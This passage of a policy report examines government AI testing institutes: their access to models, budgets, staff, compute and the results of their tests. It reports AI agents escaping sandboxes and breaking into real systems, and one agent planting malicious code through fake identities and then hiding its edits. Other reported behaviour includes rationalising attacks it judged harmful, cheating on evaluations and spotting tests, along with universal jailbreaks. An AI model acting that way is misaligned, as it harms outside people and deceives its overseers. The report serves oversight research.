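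Governments generally cannot see how AI companies use their models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where companies must submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An institute testing the same models through an API, which lets software send requests to a model remotely, might have learned that they could hack, but not whether OpenAI's sandbox would hold or whether its monitors would notice an escape. CAISI has evaluated some unreleased models, which helps, but an evaluation of a model does not cover the company's systems around it.

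*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

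The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. METR and Redwood are private organisations, but governments already put inspectors inside banks and nuclear plants, and an AI institute could similarly put evaluators inside AI developers if they agreed.

### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Under these memorandums of understanding, it would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would also do joint research with the companies, and it planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

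On 5 May 2026 CAISI added national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agency said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memorandums.

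NIST has made some of the practice public:

- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.
- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- The agreements support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part.

NIST's announcements do not give a minimum testing period, a definition of a "major" model, or a rule on what CAISI may publish. NIST also did not say in May which terms had changed, how many of the 40 evaluations involved unreleased models, or how a company's model gets into a classified facility. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether CAISI typically gets three days or three weeks to test a model. Executive Order 14409,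 which President Trump signed in June 2026, separately asks developers to give the government a voluntary 30-day window to examine some new models.

### The British arrangements

UK AISI's access is also voluntary, and more of the detail about it comes from companies than from government. The AI Security Institute confirmed in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It also has a memorandum with Google DeepMind, which the company's Isaac and Larter describe as focused on foundational safety and security research. A research partnership like this does not necessarily entitle the institute to access each new model.

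In September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards for approved users, without giving it to UK AISI first. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Only selected American organisations could use the model. That restriction alone does not explain the decision, because UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar one, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

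A fuller explanation, which emerged later that month, was that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The request became public two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

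The US government reversed course in October. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). So in practice the institute's early access depends on the US government as well as on the companies' goodwill.

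### Why developers limit access, and what can be done

Theft is the most serious worry. A helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal, and a rival could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and design. The Congressional Research Service adds that a government holding sensitive details of many models becomes a target. Developers can reduce the risk by letting testers run some deeper analyses through a controlled interface instead of giving them the weights. They can also log what testers do and set their accounts to expire.

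Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising evaluators, and requiring a cooling-off period before they can work for a competitor. Companies may also fear that evaluators will find something embarrassing or legally awkward. The proposed answer is to give the company a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps control of the conclusions.

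Providing this access takes staff time and can delay a release. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would save some of that time, but building a secure interface to prevent theft would add to the work and the delay. The burden grows if a dozen governments each want their own test. Scale AI, which sells testing, has proposed that developers test once and share the results with a network of institutes. That would suit common benchmarks, but a government is unlikely to share tests based on its own intelligence.

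Testing on company premises keeps the model and documents under the developer's physical control, but an institute that types a classified question into a company's computer could reveal what its government knows about a weapon.

In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for organisations to compute together without revealing their data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research into testing AI while the model, the data or the benchmark stays confidential. The work will use OpenMined's PySyft software.

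OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test in which Singapore's institute ran its unpublished prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure enclaves, hardware that keeps data hidden while processing it. The institute could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. A 2024 trial between Anthropic and UK AISI had used only public material, including GPT-2, an old model whose weights anyone can download.

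The Singapore test shows that the method can work with real secrets on both sides, though Flash-Lite was a small model and long agent tasks would be more demanding. The method also carries a security risk, because a developer that cannot see the prompts cannot notice a tester misusing a helpful-only model. The developer therefore still has to trust the institute's staff.

### Open-weight models

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission and for as long as it likes. The developer may still keep training data and internal test results secret.

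The timing of access matters for open models because downloaded copies cannot be recalled. CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after the company had released it in June 2026, when people had already downloaded copies. The developer of a closed model can still add a safeguard or withdraw the product after release. The American review process planned in August 2026 would not solve this problem because it covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

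Testing open-weight models after release is still useful to defenders. If an institute finds that a newly published model can exploit a common type of software flaw, it can warn hospitals and banks to fix flaws of that type first. Speed matters more than in a pre-release test because attackers can start using the model on the same day as the institute.

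## What staff, money, computing power and secure facilities does it need?

To test a model on the day it comes out, an institute must already have the staff, the computers and a secure place to run it. Governments spend very different amounts on this. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, gives its institute far less money than the United Kingdom gives its own.

### How much money the institutes have

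In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. CAISI's total was made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. The Associated Press report published by ABC News in November put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

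The two ratios apparently differ because they use different budget figures. DSIT (2025) gave UK AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. Those sums are about $88 million and $80 million at the October 2026 rate of about $1.34 to the pound used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The first is 5.9 times $15 million and the second is eight times $10 million, so Transformer apparently used the £66 million figure and the Associated Press the £60 million one.

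Under the 2026/27 plan, UK AISI has eight times CAISI's funding, or 5.4 times if the loan is included. The higher figure is the better guide to lasting capacity, because CAISI can hardly create permanent jobs with a loan that runs out after two years. Even the $10 million is a maximum, since Congress appropriated "up to" that amount for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

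The British government originally planned to cut the institute's budget by 9% in cash terms and then hold it flat, which DSIT said would "maintain current operations". HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then announced an additional £120 million for the institute that October. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would add £40 million a year and bring its annual budget to about £100 million, though DSIT called its own figures a guide. As Computer Weekly reported in July 2026, UK AISI has also moved from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which may present the budget differently.

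| Resource | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | £66m in 2025/26; £60m planned for 2026/27 (about $80m) | Up to $10m from Congress in fiscal 2026, plus about $5m of loan |
| New money | £120m announced in October 2026 | $20m a year in a House bill; $100m in a draft act |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Less than a third of UK AISI's total, according to Transformer |
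| Computing | Priority access to national machines worth over £1.5bn | Rented hardware for its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro |

The European Union's AI Office is harder to compare with these two because it uses part of its budget and staff to enforce the EU's AI Act.

### What kinds of people

Testing for national-security risks requires several professions that can't easily substitute for one another. Suppose a model writes instructions for growing a dangerous virus. A machine-learning engineer can get the model to give its best answer, but a virologist is needed to recognize that step six would kill the culture. An intelligence analyst may know whether any group is attempting this and whether earlier attempts failed at the same step. In cyber tests, a security specialist builds the practice network and checks that the model's attack was genuine. Software engineers keep the testing system running,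 and statisticians work out how many test runs are needed to support a conclusion.

UK AISI's technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. In its 2025–26 annual report, DSIT (2026) said AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. AISI says its technical staff came from companies, universities and non-profits, and that its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the prime minister's office and the national security community. Transformer's ratio of more than three to one is plausible, but Transformer gives no headcounts, so readers can't check the ratio against DSIT's figure.

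If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, the $10 million budget would pay for roughly 33 people and leave nothing for computing. Split among cyber, biology, chemistry, safeguards and engineering, that is six or seven people per field. They might manage to evaluate one model at a time, but in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic launched three at about the same time. At the same cost per person, UK AISI's budget would pay for about 270 people. It has fewer technical staff than that, partly because it also pays for other things, including more than £15 million in research grants.

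Departures also disrupt a small office more than a large one. If only two people at an institute know how to run its biology tests, one resignation can delay the next test by months. The Associated Press reported departures from CAISI, and in October 2026 the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

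### Pay and secondments

Governments cannot match what frontier companies pay experienced researchers, who often receive shares as well as a salary. The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill to put CAISI into law, would narrow the gap for up to 15 technical experts. The commerce secretary could ignore the usual federal pay scales and pay them as much as the vice president earns. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed an amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew it, saying that the right number was not yet clear.

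Some leading researchers join despite lower pay. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment, was CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026. Well-known researchers may accept less money for influence and early access to models. Mid-level staff get less of both, so the pay gap probably does the most damage at their level, where most of the testing happens.

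Secondments, in which another employer lends someone for a fixed period, suit skills that an institute needs only occasionally, such as a virologist's expertise in designing a single uplift study. DSIT brings in outsiders through an Expert Exchange Programme and, more recently, a unit that recruits AI specialists for government. The American bill would require annual reports to Congress on gaps in CAISI's staffing, including any recommendations for filling them through fellowships and temporary postings from other agencies or outside government. CAISI also draws on partners' expertise, as when Scale AI built the DualChem chemistry benchmark.

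Staff on loan take their knowledge with them when they return to their employers, so an institute needs enough permanent employees to explain a year later how a test worked. Staff on loan from an AI company may also have a conflict of interest if they test the products of the company they will return to.

### Why longer tasks cost more

At each step of a task, an AI agent's model reads the record so far, writes its next command, and adds the result to the record. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps. That is 210,000 tokens for a 20-step task and 20.1 million for a 200-step task, so ten times as many steps require about 96 times as much reading. Real bills rise less steeply, because many companies charge less for text the model has already read, and agents can summarise old parts of the record.

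Repeated attempts multiply the cost. With 60 tasks and 20 attempts at each, an institute makes 1,200 runs. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, the short tasks cost about $500 in all and the long ones about $48,000. Testing four versions of the model with three set-ups each raises the cost of the long tasks to about $580,000. An institute with $80 million can do this for every important model, but ten such evaluations would use more than half of a $10 million budget.

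As models become more autonomous, testing costs more because tests have to be long enough to challenge them. A flat cash budget will then pay for fewer tests, or for tests with lower token caps, which understate what models can do. In 2026 UK AISI released optstop, a free tool for using computing time more carefully. It keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable.

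Testers can save a lot of computing time by varying the number of runs per task. To estimate a success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, they need 100 runs if the true rate is 50%, but only 19 if it is 95%. Giving every task 100 runs would waste most of the computing time spent on tasks the model nearly always solves.

Evaluating agents also takes more staff time, because someone has to read what an agent did over hundreds of steps. UK AISI has released two tools that speed up this reading, Inspect Scout and Transect, but a specialist still has to decide whether a strange action was a mistake, a trick or a real attack.

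### Whose computers

UK AISI has priority access to the AI Research Resource and the national exascale programme, whose computers are together worth more than £1.5 billion. The institute shares them with other researchers, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computing time it gets. One of the machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in July 2025. The US Department of Energy also has supercomputers, and Transformer cites the department's computing agreement with AI companies as one reason some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI there.

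A national supercomputer is most useful for testing open-weight models. To test closed models, which normally run on the developer's computers, the institute needs money for tokens or an allowance from the developer. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside £100 million from the government. Such credits would let a testing institute run more tests, but if it depended on them, the companies it tests would control how many it could run.

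### Keeping dangerous models in

Secure facilities stop a model from reaching the outside world during a test and keep secrets from people who shouldn't see them.

UK AISI had a serious security failure in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised attack through a software supply chain. By October, UK AISI had changed the security of its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained. That summer, it had also used frontier models to search its research platform for badly configured settings.

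The safest test environment has no internet connection, but many realistic hacking tasks involve downloading tools or looking things up. Engineers can build imitation websites and software stores inside the sandbox or limit the connection to a few approved addresses, or staff can watch a run and stop it if necessary. These measures cost money and become more necessary as models improve. An institute that spends too little on them may endanger the public.

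### Classified rooms and cleared staff

Many tests, including those for general hacking skill, refusals, jailbreaks and most loss-of-control behaviour, need only public or harmless material. Some tests need secret information about the weapons themselves, as well as intelligence about attackers. In a nuclear test, a specialist may have to compare the model's answer with classified weapon designs. In a cyber test, a model may find a software flaw that an intelligence agency already knows about but has kept secret.

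An institute needs locked rooms and separate computers for this work. If the model is closed, the developer must also agree to put a copy in the secure facility or build a protected connection to it. Copying the weights into the facility makes it a target for thieves, so its security must satisfy both the developer and the intelligence agencies.

Most institutes will have to borrow some of these resources from other government bodies. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, UK AISI's partners include the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the science arm of the Ministry of Defence. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, which should make it easier to ask for help. The American bill would require CAISI's director to consult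 the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. The energy department is essential for nuclear questions because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

Borrowing specialists and facilities from an existing weapons laboratory costs less than building a second one, but the laboratory can withdraw its specialists in a crisis, when the institute needs them most. It may also classify test results, in which case the engineers who designed the test may be unable to see them.

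Security vetting slows hiring. Investigators look into a candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past, which can take months for the most sensitive posts. A six-month wait is longer than the gap between some model releases. American clearances also generally require citizenship, which rules out many of the foreign researchers who work in US AI laboratories. To limit the disruption, an institute can have new staff build tools and run unclassified tests while they wait, and keep classified work to a small team that it recruits before a crisis begins.

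### The proposals in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee passed unanimously in June 2026, would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The $20 million is double what Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026, but only a third more than the $15 million that includes the loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this money CAISI could do roughly what it does now, but slightly better and slightly more of it.

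Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew that amendment too. Transformer's sources attributed this to House rules, which stop a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. For CAISI, that ceiling was $20 million. Roll Call quotes Brian Babin, chairman of the House Science Committee, as supporting a higher figure but not one that would "undermine future progress on the bill", which fits this explanation. The $20 million is therefore a poor guide to what the work costs. Obernolte said that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needs.

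The $100 million figure also appears in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is about £75 million, more than UK AISI's planned £60 million. By July 2026 the draft had little chance of passing in the current Congress, because most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state AI laws. In November CAISI's allocation was still $10 million.

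The smaller bill would expire five years after becoming law, possibly partway through the last year of authorised funding. That is a drawback for anyone considering a career at CAISI, but several years of legal existence would still be more secure than the present arrangement, and Transformer argues that this stability could help CAISI attract staff. Money alone won't solve the hiring problem if CAISI is still limited to 15 well-paid experts.

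### Sharing the work

Institutes can avoid some costs by dividing the work. UK AISI coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to a written answer by the minister Baroness Lloyd in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The network develops common ways of running and reporting tests, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue this work. Common methods let one institute use another's results without repeating the test. An international exercise in 2025 tried out ways of testing agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information.

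Agreements between two institutes vary in what they cover. The UK-US memorandum of April 2024 covers joint testing, research, access to models and staff exchanges. The UK's agreement with Australia's institute, announced in May 2026, covers good practice in evaluation and shared research findings. The UK issued a joint statement with Germany in June 2026, and has agreements with Singapore and other partners.

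Sharing methods is much easier than sharing models, since Britain loses nothing if Australia adopts a British test. A memorandum between institutes can't guarantee access to an unreleased model, and UK AISI's memorandum with its US counterpart did not stop the White House from asking companies to hold models back from UK AISI. Intelligence is also hard to share widely. Baroness Lloyd said that UK AISI works "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners on national security matters, and a country that isn't one of those partners may receive a general warning without the evidence behind it.

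### What a small country can borrow

A small country can start with free tools. UK AISI has published its Inspect testing platform, dozens of ready-made evaluations, and parts of the engineering system behind its own tests. Any institute can rent computers by the hour and run these on open-weight models, so it would gain little by rebuilding a general hacking benchmark that Britain already maintains. It can also read the British and American results and join international exercises.

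Other countries' results may still miss local risks. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Latvian. A British practice network may be very different from the software in a small country's power stations. Foreign testers also have little reason to find out which of that country's hospitals still run old systems. The country needs its own staff to test for these risks. They need links to its cyber and intelligence services, and enough technical skill to notice when a foreign result doesn't apply.

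A government that can afford only ten specialists would do better to hire four security experts, three machine-learning engineers, two people who know its infrastructure and one biologist than to try to cover every possible threat. It could borrow other biology and chemistry expertise from universities and defence laboratories. It should clear at least two or three of the ten for secret work so that they can receive classified warnings from allies about new models.

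## How well has government testing worked so far?

Government testers have found flaws in models before release, and UK AISI's measurements of hacking ability were directionally correct. But in July 2026 one of the institute's own tests led to an attack on real people, and newer models often recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to trust. The published record covers only part of the work and is much fuller for UK AISI than for CAISI.

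### Flaws the developers had missed

The two institutes published joint results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for o1 that December, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. They tested both models before release but published the results afterwards, so outside scientists could not use them to judge the models before launch. In July 2026 the institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to compare its hacking ability with that of American models, not to find flaws that its developer could fix.

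Attacks on safeguards are better evidence that the testers found something new. In spring 2026, UK AISI's specialists found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agent tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute then found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's report on the model, adds that the jailbroken model seemed to keep all its hacking skill.

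OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks that UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. If testers find a new universal jailbreak in every round, many more remain to be found, so it is unclear how much harder the fixes made the model to misuse.

Nobody knows what would have happened without UK AISI. OpenAI had not fixed these flaws when the institute found them, but a private tester might have found them a week later. Developers also pay rewards for reported flaws and use outside companies as testers. For example, UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, but another outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

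### Why developers credit one institute more than the other

Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. In July 2026 Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's joint card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

The section headings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models fit that account. Four headings name UK AISI, and none names CAISI. The four sections cover hacking ability, resistance to jailbreaks, alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended) and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning.

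Earlier documents gave CAISI more credit. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on CAISI's biology and cyber evaluations and another on UK AISI's cyber evaluation. In its 2025 account of working with the two institutes, OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

Confidential reporting could explain much of the difference. CAISI coordinates its cyber, chemical and biological tests with other agencies, according to a March 2026 NIST presentation, and companies cannot publish classified findings in a system card. Transformer also reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The ban was either partial or short-lived, because the Kimi K3 assessment came out in July and NIST later published work on GLM-5.3. Transformer's sources said CAISI was still testing frontier models, so secrecy is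 a more likely explanation than inactivity.

Secrecy is probably not the whole explanation. UK AISI also works with intelligence agencies, yet it appears in the cards. It also has far more people looking for flaws. But most of the 40-odd evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 are unpublished, and a test of what a model can do may not produce a vulnerability to list. Readers cannot tell from the cards how many flaws CAISI has found.

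### Did the measurements anticipate real attacks?

UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. Over that period, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from about 10% to 50%.

Progress then sped up. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AppSec Adventures' summary of the institute's results, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The model was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. With only ten attempts, the 95%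 interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, but even one success shows that the model can complete the attack.

In May 2026 UK AISI reported that recent models had exceeded its previous trends for the length of cyber tasks they could complete. Officials who had planned around those trends would have underestimated the models. The institute's phrase for the doubling time, "every few months", also covers a wide range of growth rates, from fourfold a year if the doubling takes six months to sixteenfold if it takes three.

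On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

The timing fits UK AISI's measurements quite well. In July the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so on that estimate attackers would have gained open-weight models of similar ability between early August and early November.

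The kind of attack the centre has seen matches UK AISI's tests less well. The centre said that the attacks were not novel, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Such attacks may not need a model that can take over a company network. UK AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they were not designed to show how well ordinary precautions would hold up against thousands of low-cost attempts. In the spring, no model had yet completed "Cooling Tower", the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system.

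UK AISI was right that AI models' hacking ability was rising quickly and spreading to open models. But nobody can say how accurate its warning was, because a model's score on a cyber range cannot be converted into an expected number of attacks. It is also unknown how many attacks there would have been if defenders had not had the warning. There is even less evidence to check biological weapons measurements against, because the outcome testers worry about is very rare.

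### The test that attacked real people

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using 122 runs across seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work. It did not tell the agents to leave real people and websites alone. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules.

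In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

UK AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. OpenAI says that in one of those two actions, the model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view.

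Agents misbehaved in nine of 43 runs (21%), but this is not a reliable rate of misbehaviour because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so misconduct in one run may have made misconduct in later runs more likely.

The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and the investigation found no resulting harm. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, so UK AISI is generous in saying that the behaviour surfaced in a "controlled evaluation". The institute itself says that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

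UK AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. It adds that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic first said that the incident showed a need for "a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Ticong reports that by the end of August the company had acknowledged that failures in both security controls and model behaviour contributed, and had paused some external cyber evaluations.

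The two accounts are compatible, and the figures suggest that both the set-up and the model were at fault. Without an internet connection, no agent could have reached the maintainer. But the other five models took no unsanctioned action in the remaining 44 runs, so the connection alone does not explain what Mythos 5 did.

Private testers made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models got into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The company found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January. A tester that knows of no earlier incidents may therefore just not have searched thoroughly.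 UK AISI began a similar search and had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Replaying the incident

UK AISI then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's full record with a summary so that the model can keep working. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet connection. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

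After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a model's answers about right and wrong to predict what it will do during a difficult task.

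The researchers also read the models' reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers have. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, and Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". A monitor that reads the reasoning may accept these arguments.

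To see whether the behaviour was more widespread, they put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason stated for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
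| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 did not attempt the attack mostly because it predicted the attack would fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have attempted it.

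The table also shows a weakness in pre-release testing. Anthropic's June system card, to which UK AISI contributed alignment testing, described Mythos 5's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. In the later simulations, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its record, which may have lowered its rate, but the general assessment still missed a large difference. The card did note that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals. UK AISI says it had not anticipated the extent or severity of what happened in July.

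The institute had the new test ready sooner for GPT-6 Astra. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the institute tested the model around its launch in early September. It published the simulation results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release.

### Scores that models cheat to get

A safe test can still give a wrong answer if the model cheats. NIST describes two kinds of cheating that CAISI had found by late November 2025 by searching its past transcripts. In the first, the model finds the solution somewhere it should not have looked, such as in an online walkthrough of a hacking challenge. In the second, it exploits a gap in the scoring. For example, some models were supposed to exploit a particular flaw but instead crashed a server by flooding it with traffic, and the automatic scoring counted this as success.

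CAISI found that models solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of transcripts for Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and in about the same share for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The share was at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal test of known software flaws. Removing the cheats from that test would lower the average success rate by nearly five percentage points, enough to change the order of two closely matched models. All these figures are minimums, because CAISI could count only the cheating it detected.

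In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. By then, cheating had a much larger effect on some results than before. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own, and got 11.3 hours if it counted the model's shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. An official would draw very different conclusions from those two figures.

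CAISI recommends reading transcripts, closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly. Cutting off internet access would also block many walkthroughs and would have prevented the July attack. But some cheating is useful evidence about security. A real attacker may be willing to crash a hospital's server, so testers should report that ability separately from the skill they set out to measure.

### Models that recognise a test

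A model that detects a test may behave worse as well as better. It may attack if it treats its whole environment as a simulation in which nobody can be hurt, and the test will then overstate the danger.

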